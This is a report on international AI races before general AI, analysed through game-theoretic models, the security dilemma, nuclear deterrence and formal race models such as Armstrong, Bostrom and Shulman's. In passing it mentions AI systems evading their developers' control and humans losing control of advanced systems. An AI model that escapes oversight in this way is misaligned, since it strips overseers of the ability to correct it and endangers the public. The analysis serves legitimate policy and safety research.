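# Negative-sum AI competition between states before general AI, and what arms-race dynamics predict

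## What an AI race is and when it is negative-sum

An AI race is a competition in which each side speeds up building or deploying artificial intelligence because it fears that a rival will do so first. The main rivals are the United States and China, along with the companies that build the most capable systems. Most writing about the race is about who will first build a machine that matches or exceeds humans in general ability, and whether anyone will be able to control it. Others argue that rivals can do severe damage before then, while AI is powerful but still limited, through war, accidents, sabotage and wasted effort, and can end up collectively worse off than if none of them had competed.

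Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives reasons to expect a negative-sum race under some conditions but not others. Experiments, war games and earlier arms races give some idea of which conditions hold.

### Who races, and for what

Competition is a race in this sense only if fear of a rival changes the pace. Two firms that would build the same systems at the same speed without each other are not racing. Some narrower definitions also include reduced safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes developers or "state-like actors" who build and deploy AI rapidly for strategic or economic advantage, raising the risk that they release unsafe systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise treats a willingness to give up some safety for advantage as part of racing. The broader definition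 leaves open how much safety racers give up, since that is an empirical question.

Firms race for a first-mover advantage, the extra gain from reaching a capability before a rival does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists its usual components as market share, the best staff and data, and the chance to set industry standards. States race for military and economic power. Some firms fall between the two because they act for a state, or say they do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how US officials and AI companies cite competition with China as a reason to regulate lightly. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

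The interests of a state and its companies still differ. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers for the research organisation RAND (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps points out that commercial developers lead most of the advanced work and often have different timelines and incentives from governments. A government can therefore be in a race without controlling its speed.

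### General AI and the window before it

General AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), here means a system that can do most tasks a person can do, across fields, with a degree of autonomy. The editors of the RAND collection found roughly those elements in most of their contributors' definitions, but definitions vary. Under the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the system must cover most economically valuable work, do it better than people, and run with high autonomy, as 吴 (2026) explains in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead compares a system's range and skill with those of a well-educated adult, scoring it from 0 to 100% on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way.

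The window before general AI is the time when AI is strong enough to shift power between rivals but is not yet general and autonomous. Each side's interim payoff is what it gains or loses in each period of the window, such as from a stolen secret, a won battle or a crashed power grid. Kreps calls the window the "pre-AGI zone", and her view that it is the most dangerous part of the race is disputed. The window's length is also disputed. In the same volume, Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years off, while Miles Brundage expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

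Events have since favoured the shorter estimate. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as closer to real office work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for the systems of 2024 and 2025, which failed the educated-adult test because they were excellent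 in some areas and badly deficient in others, such as long-term memory.

By some definitions current in 2025, the window may be closing in December 2026 or may already have closed. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions it closed several years ago. By stricter definitions it is still open. Judging harm usually doesn't require settling when the window closes, because it depends on whether the AI involved in a given event was narrow or needed people to direct it. Claims about the window are no longer pure forecasts, though, because some of the evidence is already available.

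### How much harm counts

This report covers severe but non-existential harm: mass death, war, or large economic or political damage from which humanity can recover. Harm is existential if it permanently destroys humanity's future, through extinction or irreversible collapse.

California law sets a numerical threshold that can serve as a floor for catastrophic harm. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces it as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.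 The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

Only the size of the statute's threshold is useful here, because its other terms exclude harms that matter a great deal in a rivalry between states. The statute excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a war in which American forces lawfully used AI would fall outside it however many people died. Its single-incident rule also excludes damage that builds up over thousands of small events.

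The harm can range from a bad industrial accident, at the floor, to a nuclear war whose survivors can rebuild, at the ceiling. An argument that such an accident is likely doesn't show that a nuclear war is.

### A contest that burns its own prize

Suppose two equally strong states compete, and the loser must give the winner $100 billion. Each state decides how much to spend on AI and can't recover that money. Each state's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If neither spends anything, a coin toss decides the winner.

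The transfer by itself is zero-sum: what one gains the other loses, and the total stays the same. The spending changes that. If state A spends *x* and state B spends *y*, A wins 100 with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*) and loses 100 otherwise, so its expected result is

100(*x* − *y*)/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

One more unit of spending raises A's expected transfer by 200*y*/(*x* + *y*)². A keeps spending until that gain falls to 1, the cost of the unit. B reasons the same way. When both spend the same amount, the gain is 50/*x*, which equals 1 when each spends 50.

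If A spent 51 while B stayed at 50, A's expected transfer would rise by 0.99, less than the extra 1 it spent. If A spent 49, it would save 1, but its expected transfer would fall by 1.01. Neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, which makes this pair of choices a Nash equilibrium.

Each state still has an even chance of winning, just as it would if neither had spent anything. On average each ends 50 down, and together they have spent 100, as much as the stake. This is a negative-sum competition, meaning that the participants together end worse off than if none had competed. The winner still comes out ahead, finishing 50 up, while the loser finishes 150 down.

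Now suppose haste causes accidents that hurt both states, so that every unit either state spends adds 0.25 of expected damage to each. A now stops spending when the gain from another unit falls to 1.25, because it counts the added damage to itself. B does the same, and each spends 40 instead of 50. But neither counts the equal damage it does to the other. With combined spending of 80, each state suffers 20 in expected accident damage on top of the 40 it spent, for a total loss of 60. Both states are more cautious than they would be without the risk of accidents, but they still end up poorer.

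A race can also be positive-sum, with a larger total than if nobody had competed. In a version of the example without accidents, each state can copy what the other builds, so every unit one spends is worth 1.2 to the other. Each still spends 50 in equilibrium, because its own spending brings it none of that benefit. But each now gains 60 from the other's spending, which leaves it 10 better off than if neither had competed.

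Copying of this sort does happen in AI. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, call the "AI race" a misnomer partly because anyone can run the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one person's use does not stop another's. This point is strong for commercial software but much weaker for a military lead, which is valuable because the rival does not have the same thing. Whether a real AI race is negative-sum therefore depends on how much of the stake is a transfer, how much of the spending is useful anyway, and how large the shared dangers are. The contest is the worst case on the first two counts, because the whole stake is a transfer and none of the spending is useful for anything else.

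### Three standard games

The contest is easier to compare with other situations if each state can only spend nothing or spend 50. Game theorists call the first move restraint (or cooperation) and the second defection. In an AI race, restraint means holding back, and defection means speeding up by sacrificing safety. Pacing is a form of restraint in which work continues, but AI capability advances no faster than safety research and institutions can match.

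With no accidents, the contest gives these results, A's first and B's second:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −100, +50 |
| **A races** | +50, −100 | −50, −50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B holds back (+50 against 0) or races (−50 against −100). The same is true for B, so both race and get −50 each, when both would have got 0 by holding back. Promises do not help when the game is played once, because each side gains by breaking them.

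Now add an accident that costs each state 100, and suppose that it happens whenever anyone races at all:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −200, −50 |
| **A races** | −50, −200 | −150, −150 |

The game is now a stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies to relations between states. Hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each side here prefers restraint if the other holds back and racing if the other races. Leaving aside equilibria in which the players choose at random, there are two, mutual restraint, which is good for both, and mutual racing, which is bad for both. Which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other to hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will do so is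 at least one half.

Suppose instead that one careful state is enough to prevent the accident, so that it happens only when both race:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −100, +50 |
| **A races** | +50, −100 | −150, −150 |

This is a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards a crash until one swerves. Mutual racing is now the worst outcome for both states, so a state that is sure its rival will race does better to yield. There are two equilibria, and in each, one state races and the other yields. As Jervis explains, each state then tries to convince the other that it will not yield, and looking reckless becomes useful.

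The three tables differ only in the accident. In both altered games, the accident must reduce each side's payoff by more than 50 to change the game; if the loss is smaller, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. So people who disagree about how dangerous hurried AI is will often disagree, without noticing, about which game they are in. *Against racing to AGI* presents the prisoner's dilemma as the model that advocates of racing rely on, then disputes it because racing carries large risks for the racer, may bring smaller benefits than advertised, and makes the opponent more likely to race. Babic and Wong think the stag hunt fits better. Formal models of AI races include the risk explicitly in their equations. The tables here cannot settle how large it is.

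### The security dilemma

In the stag hunt, both sides prefer to cooperate and can still fail to do so. States have a particular reason to fail, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and so provoke a response. Bars on the windows protect a house without threatening the neighbors. But the navy that Britain needed before the First World War to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever Britain intended.

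The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not see it. Jervis quotes a 1949 hearing on the NATO treaty in which the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the alliance. A leader who reasons this way will take a rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions, while the rival probably takes the first state's arms as proof of the same.

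Jervis argues that restraint is more likely when both sides gain more from mutual restraint, lose more from mutual defection, gain less from racing alone, and are more confident that the other will hold back. In Jervis's view, the strongest influence is how much a state loses when it holds back and the other does not. A state that can survive that loss can wait to see what the other does. In the stag hunt above, if the loss were 160 instead of 200, A would need only a one-in-six chance that B would hold back, rather than one in two, to do the same.

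In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis argues that the dilemma also eases when defence has the advantage over attack, or when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition poorly. Kreps notes that there are no missiles to count, and that progress lies in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot easily assess. This makes verification (checking that the other side is keeping an agreement) hard. It also makes a preventive attack possible, meaning sabotage or force used to stop a rival before it gains a capability, because a state that cannot tell how far ahead its rival is may decide that striking now is safer than waiting.

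### Which harms to blame on racing

AI will do some harm with or without a race. Thieves will use it for fraud even if a single careful company makes it. Anyone who claims that racing caused a harm should be able to answer three questions about that harm.

To judge whether a race caused a harm, we have to ask whether the harm would have happened without a rival. One contributor to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* expects competition to push firms into releasing models even when people inside the firm think outsized harms are probable. That may well be right, but a monopolist short of revenue might release the same model in the same week. Often the harm would most likely have happened anyway, but later. That delay matters a lot if defences would have been ready by then, but otherwise not much.

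It also matters whether the harm falls on others. A company that rushes out a bad product and loses its customers bears that loss itself, so it had every reason to consider the risk beforehand. A state that hurries an untested missile-warning system into service endangers its rival and the neighbours of both. This harm to others is the 0.25 that each state in the contest left out of its calculation, and because no state in the race bears the damage it does to others, the race produces too much of it.

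Planners tend to overlook whether mutual restraint would have avoided the harm. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would follow if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, and it favoured building. It did not consider the case in which neither built. But restraint between two rivals may also not be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries, and warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of many actors determines what happens to all. If a third party would have caused the same accident a year later, a deal between Washington and Beijing would have delayed it by only a year.

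Some cases pass all three tests easily. In an example from *The AI Risk Spectrum*, one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, and the others cut theirs to keep up. All of them end up with less safety than they wanted and in much the same relative positions as before. If someone then uses one of these models to bring down a hospital network, the race is to blame if the skipped tests would have caught the problem, but not if the attacker used an older model that its developer had tested properly and released without rushing.

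## The argument that serious harm comes before general AI

In the window before general AI, people still direct AI systems, and the systems still fail at many ordinary tasks. The argument that a race can do severe damage even then has six premises:

1. AI short of general AI already shifts military and economic power.
2. A rival that delays in order to test its systems loses ground.
3. Rivals therefore field systems before they understand them.
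4. Part of the damage falls on others.
5. No side can end the danger by stopping alone.
6. The limits of such systems, together with nuclear deterrence, keep the damage below extinction.

If the first five premises hold, racing causes serious harm. If the sixth also holds, that harm has an upper limit. Even all six together don't show that the race is negative-sum, because the harm would also have to outweigh the benefits.

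### Power without general intelligence

Autonomous weapons are the clearest example of narrow AI that could change relations between states. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that governments hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die, and that replacing soldiers with machines reduces that hesitation. They expect equally matched states to have more small clashes, any of which could escalate. They also expect less protest within a strong state when it attacks a weak one. The weak state may turn to terrorism and assassination because it cannot inflict many casualties on the battlefield.

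None of this requires superhuman AI or even a malfunction. Simmons-Edler and colleagues generously assume that the weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers would, and still conclude that the problem gets worse as the weapons improve. The weapons also need little computing power. The V-Bat, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, needs a module that performs 100 trillion operations per second, while the American threshold for restricting chip exports in 2023 was 48 times higher.

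Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was nowhere near large enough to count as an arms race. He put more weight on productivity gains, which compound over time and indirectly add to national power. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also acknowledged in 2024 that few countries had many autonomous weapons and that no country's defence relied on them, though they expected this to change within five to ten years. New designs also take time to matter. As the political scientist James Fearon points out in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, even a brilliant plan for a drone swarm requires factories, and an army that adopts it has thousands of further decisions to make.

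These objections dispute how soon and how much power will shift, but not in which direction. The claim that cheaper war leads to more war is less certain. A state that loses a drone in a clash between machines has no dead pilot to avenge, so its leaders may find it easier not to retaliate.

### Delay and haste

In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), Scharre argued that the real danger for each country is that everyone will believe there is a race and rush unsafe systems into service, not that it will fall behind in AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary. Work knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents, and expected the United States to adopt them only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". A Chinese official could hold the same position in good faith. An ambiguous report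 about the other side's programme might then be enough to lead both countries to adopt these weapons.

A careful state loses less ground if it can catch up easily. *Against racing to AGI* points out that followers can train their models on the outputs of the leader's model, and that a well-resourced state can probably steal the model itself. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach general AI first, expecting to use it better than they do. Speed also matters less to a state that is far ahead or far behind, since a few months of testing would hardly change its position. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper, notes that researchers had long known that competition increases risk-taking when others suffer part of the harm, but had not adequately studied how this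 varies with the rivals' positions or with how much performance a safer system gives up.

However, leaders act on their beliefs about how much harm a delay would do, so they can find it intolerable even when the actual harm would be very small. The introduction to a roundtable, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes militaries testing and fielding new weapons in response to hype.

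Armies want equipment that works, so haste doesn't necessarily produce bad weapons. In an article that the Atlantic Council quotes, Laura Resnik Samotin, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn say that AI must be safe and reliable to be effective, but they think the United States risks more by moving too slowly than by moving too fast.

But an army's interest in performance covers only some of what safety requires. A buyer will find out on the test range if a missile misses, but a warning system can work well for years and then misread an unusual military exercise during a crisis. Competition rewards accuracy in tests much more than work on rare failures, which takes time and doesn't make the system look any better.

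Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, doubts that any amount of care would eliminate such failures. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he draws on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital networks to argue that the American military will, on a number of occasions, lose control of what it creates. He also argues that nobody can reliably estimate the risk, and that the usual remedy of keeping a human "in the loop" helps little and will help less over time.

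Some evidence suggests that safety standards are also slipping. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), AI developers have replaced established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones, so that armed forces can adopt large general-purpose models more quickly and with lower safety thresholds.

Military accidents also have causes other than rivalry. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces them to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software, and those flaws can exist without a race. The flaws are more dangerous when a rival is nearby. Ships depend on navigation software, and according to the paper, an accident at sea is among the likeliest ways for fighting to break out between American and Chinese forces. A race would leave less time to fix old flaws, but it would be responsible for only part of the damage.

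### Harm to others, and why one side cannot end it

Danzig argues that technological superiority is not the same as security, because a state can deter enemies from attacking but not from having accidents. New technology usually spreads soon after one state develops it, often to states with lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. If one of them accidentally releases a pathogen or a computer virus, other states suffer too. The leading state's progress therefore adds to the dangers it faces from abroad, and Danzig concludes that the United States must help its opponents keep control of their own technology.

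Zwetsloot and Dafoe call dangers of this sort structural. People usually divide the risks of AI into misuse, when someone uses it unethically, and accidents, when a system does something its makers didn't intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Structural risk comes from how a technology changes the situation in which people compete, or from how that situation shapes decisions about the technology. A risk is structural if the danger would stay about the same even if a single person behaved better.

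Their example is the European railways before the First World War. Mobilisation timetables interlocked, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, this helped turn a crisis in which many decisions were defensive into a general war, even though nobody misused the railways and the trains ran as intended. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered, but any technology that leaves less time for decisions could have a similar effect.

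Competition can also lead engineers to make a system less safe. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors'. Regulators and courts can change such incentives within a country, but no authority has that power over states, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that unilateral action often won't be enough.

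Competitors give up more than safety. Allan Dafoe has since extended the point to what he calls value erosion, in which intense competition pushes decision-makers to sacrifice things people value when those things get in the way of winning. Dafoe's possible examples include privacy and relative equality. A government that thinks privacy law is slowing its AI companies will be tempted to weaken it. If it does, a rival that keeps its own law is at a disadvantage.

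But competition can also protect values, as it does when customers pay extra for safe cars. The values at risk are the ones that don't help anyone win. They can erode without pressure from a foreign rival, as when many people traded their privacy for free services.

The claim that no side can stop alone is also too broad. A state can do a good deal by itself, such as designing systems that recover quickly from failure, as Danzig recommends. Its restraint may also influence its rival. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, the United States would give up less by slowing down than the prisoner's dilemma suggests, though it would still be exposed to other countries' accidents.

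### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known argument for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024), but he accepts much of this, including that closely matched rivals will abandon caution. His solution is for the United States and its allies to get far enough ahead that they can stop and check. With a two-year lead, rather than a two-month one, they could spend six months on safety and stay in front.

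In this argument, states are competing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which Aschenbrenner expects soon after general AI. He compares the military advantage it would bring with the coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 dead on its own side and at least 20,000 on Iraq's. If superintelligence does decades of weapons research in a few years, a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive.

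An authoritarian winner might also rule forever, because robot soldiers and police do not join rebellions. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be too unstable to prevent this, since either side could quickly break out of it and would fear that the other was about to.

A more ordinary argument is that competition brings innovation. Even Miles Brundage, whose chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues warns of disaster, grants that competition in AI has many benefits. If enough of those benefits spill over to the rival, a race with several bad accidents could still be positive-sum.

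*Mutually Assured Deregulation* accepts that AI poses real national security problems, but argues that solving them requires stronger regulation because a race without safeguards endangers everyone. *Against racing to AGI* starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The paper then lowers the payoff for mutual racing to 1 to account for the catastrophic risks.

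Even with that change, a side that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, with a payoff of 1, than by holding back, with a payoff of 0. The reply must therefore depend on the paper's other claim, that each side can influence whether the other races, or on the possibility that mutual racing is even worse than losing.

The six premises cannot settle this dispute. Someone who thinks losing the race means permanent dictatorship can accept that it will cause accidents, and perhaps wars, and still consider it worth running. But a lead only makes anyone safer if the leading state uses it to slow down, and a government that has told its voters that national survival depends on winning will find it hard to pause for six months.

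### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Kreps argues that the main danger in the "pre-AGI zone" is uncertainty about what a rival's AI can do, which makes the security dilemma worse. She cites 1945 to 1962 as a precedent, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises between the United States and the Soviet Union over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

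She would therefore move through the zone quickly and openly. Companies would publish evaluations of their models, and governments would track computing power and energy use, so each side could follow the other's progress without seeing its code.

Kreps also expects general AI to calm crises once it arrives. It could simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions, and rivals who used shared protocols for such simulations would be less likely to misread each other. Fearon's chapter gives a reason to doubt this. No real test data exist for a war that has never happened, so it would be very hard to know whether a machine's forecasts were better than a general's or badly misleading.

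Brundage sees the speed of change as the problem. The Cold War rivals had years to develop the ideas, contacts and confidence-building measures that made deterrence fairly stable, while AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. He describes four kinds of crisis. The first is a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated forces react to each other before leaders understand what is happening. The others are a strike to stop a rival's progress, an AI-assisted biological attack or cyberattack, and loss of human control over an advanced system. He wants common safety and security standards, ways to verify that states and companies meet them, and rewards and penalties to keep them all participating.

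Since both authors want more transparency, the main question is how acceleration changes the length of the window and the danger in each year of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the window would last 20 years, with a 2% chance of a severe crisis each year. The chance of at least one is then about 33%. If doubling the pace halves the window and leaves the yearly risk unchanged, the total falls to 18%, and Kreps is right. If the yearly risk doubles to 4%, the total is again about 33%, and if it more than doubles, moving faster raises the total risk.

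Kreps relies on openness to keep the yearly risk down, but racing makes openness harder. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out if its rival doesn't. *Against racing to AGI* likewise predicts that a race will encourage secrecy, because developers don't want competitors to copy their research.

Kreps and Brundage disagree even more about timelines (15 to 30 years for Kreps, the end of 2027 for Brundage) than about remedies. If Kreps is right about the date, doubling the pace would still leave seven and a half to 15 years of ambiguity, and openness would be needed throughout. If her estimate is much too long, as the systems of 2026 suggest, little of that period is left to shorten. The case for openness therefore holds on either timeline, but the case for acceleration depends on a long one.

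Brundage's argument depends less on the date of his forecast. A flash war needs automated forces, and an AI-assisted attack needs a model that is good at biology or hacking, but neither needs a machine that can do almost every office job. If his forecast turns out to be ten years early, these routes to harm will remain, though governments will have more time to agree on standards and his warning about sudden shifts in power will look exaggerated.

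Events in 2026 have also weakened Kreps's hope that the arrival of general AI would end the ambiguity. The announcements that it had arrived came without a definition or a test, so a rival's generals can learn very little from them about what the systems could do in a war.

### Nuclear weapons as a ceiling

Fearon offers the best support for the sixth premise, arguing that nuclear-armed states would remain vulnerable to each other even after general AI or superintelligence. To escape this vulnerability, a state would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack or build a nearly perfect defence. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at the same time, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic rehearsal. The other state could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or even move missile submarines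 into Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. A missile defence also wouldn't stop a small bomb smuggled in with a shipment of drugs.

North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons keep it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon concludes that a lead in general AI, or the economic growth that came with it, would not let one nuclear power conquer another. This supports the claim that damage stays limited, but it also weakens the claim that delay is harmful, because a nuclear power that falls behind can still protect its most vital interests. Fearon accepts, however, that better targeting could help an attacker take territory from a state without nuclear weapons, and could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

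Aschenbrenner disagrees about nuclear deterrence. He forecasts that with superintelligence, better sensors could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. The sixth premise covers only the years before general AI, when a disarming attack is even harder, so the premise could be true even if Aschenbrenner is right about what follows.

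Fearon worries more about small groups. A state considering a biological weapon has to think about retaliation and infecting its own people, but a terrorist may not care about either. If AI allowed individuals everywhere to design and release deadly, infectious pathogens, Fearon considers it obvious that more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

Someone who made a dangerous agent would still have to produce and deliver it in quantity, though a pathogen that spreads by itself would reduce that problem. Experts also disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. Racing increases the danger if it gives more people capable models before defences are ready, and Brundage expects "good enough" models to spread faster than effective global safeguards. The United States and China share an interest in preventing this, as Washington and Moscow did in preventing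 the spread of nuclear weapons, but Fearon thinks biology will be harder to police because so much of the same research is valuable.

### Whether the smaller harms stay small

Nuclear deterrence limits damage by discouraging conquest, but it does so by making the worst outcome far worse. It does nothing to prevent accidents, and Fearon doesn't claim that it rules out nuclear war. He compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation. The side that cares more about the issue can outbid a side with a stronger army.

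Several of the harms that a race could cause would make these auctions more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* describes three ways this could happen:

- Autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim threatens or uses force to stop them.
- AI could help one side locate the other's nuclear weapons, or create the impression that it can.
- AI in military decision-making could leave so little time that a call on a hotline comes too late.

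Fear of an AI-enabled disarming strike could lead to war even if such a strike would fail. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Fearon's reasons for thinking that it would fail, but warns that the fear could still make states quick to launch their weapons. A weaker nuclear power might automate its launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that AI could make such a war more likely even if no AI were used in the fighting.

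*Against racing to AGI* describes an accumulative risk, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens societies and their ability to respond until several systems break down together and cannot recover. A cyberattack might use up a country's spare equipment for its power grid, and propaganda might destroy trust in its health service. A pathogen that the country could once have contained would then kill many more people. Value erosion would add to the danger by weakening the institutions that have to respond.

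This path to collapse is possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely. Disasters and near-disasters can also make governments more careful. Brundage notes that the superpowers set up nuclear hotlines only after they saw the danger in the Cuban missile crisis.

The sixth premise is therefore a reasonable judgement of what is likely, but it isn't certain. Humanity would almost certainly recover from a bad accident, a cyberattack or a limited war. Recovery from a large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is much less certain. The case for restraint doesn't depend on humanity being able to recover, since the harm is only greater if it can't. Advocates of racing rely more on recovery, because they are counting on the winner to survive whatever goes wrong during the race.

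## What games played once predict

The argument for early harm assumes that rivals cut corners on safety. Researchers have built mathematical models of AI races to study how far rivals would go and what would make them stop. In the simplest models, each side makes a single choice without seeing the other's and can't change it later. These models show what a state would have to believe about the danger, the prize and its rival for restraint to make sense, but they can't show how dangerous AI is.

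### How much safety a team gives up

Most later work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

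A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus the enmity between them. At enmity 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at enmity 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how far a team can make up for low capability by skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage if capabilities only go up to 0.5 and a small one if they go up to 10.

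The result also depends on what the teams know. Suppose there are two teams with enmity 1, and µ is 2. If neither knows any team's capability, even its own, cutting safety never gives a team a net benefit, so both choose complete safety and there are no disasters.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. A team's best safety level is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 2 takes every precaution, while a team with a capability of 0.5 accepts a 75% chance of disaster if it wins. But a weak team wins only when its rival is even weaker, which limits the overall risk to 33%.

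If both teams know everything, the leader's choice depends on the size of its lead. At enmity 1, the team behind has nothing to lose, so it would drop all its precautions to win. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety level to the size of its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster, however capable both teams are. The overall risk rises to 42%.

The same formulas give these chances of disaster for other races in which µ is 2:

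| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, but it isn't always highest when they know everyone's. If enmity and µ are both 0.5, two teams run a 67% risk when each knows both capabilities and a 78% risk when each knows only its own.

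Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, which gives competitors a reason to accept a great deal of danger for a tiny lead. At enmity 1, a disaster is also no worse than a rival's success. Someone who fears permanent dictatorship might accept that, but anyone who thinks extinction would be far worse than losing should choose a lower enmity, for which the model predicts less risk.

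### When it helps to know the rival

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the race in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and the one with the better performance is more likely, but not certain, to win. How much more likely depends on a parameter they call decisiveness. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 88% when it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model becomes the earlier one.

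Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. A state that finds it is far behind may stop taking risks, because it would probably lose anyway. Two states that find they are close will cut safety to get ahead. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness was more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness was above about 6.

Sarah Kreps's advice that rivals should reveal their progress is therefore good while success in research still depends on luck, but it could backfire late in a close race, when both sides know what they have to build and roughly how. Exaggerated claims about fast and certain progress are similarly dangerous because they persuade states that cutting corners is worth the risk.

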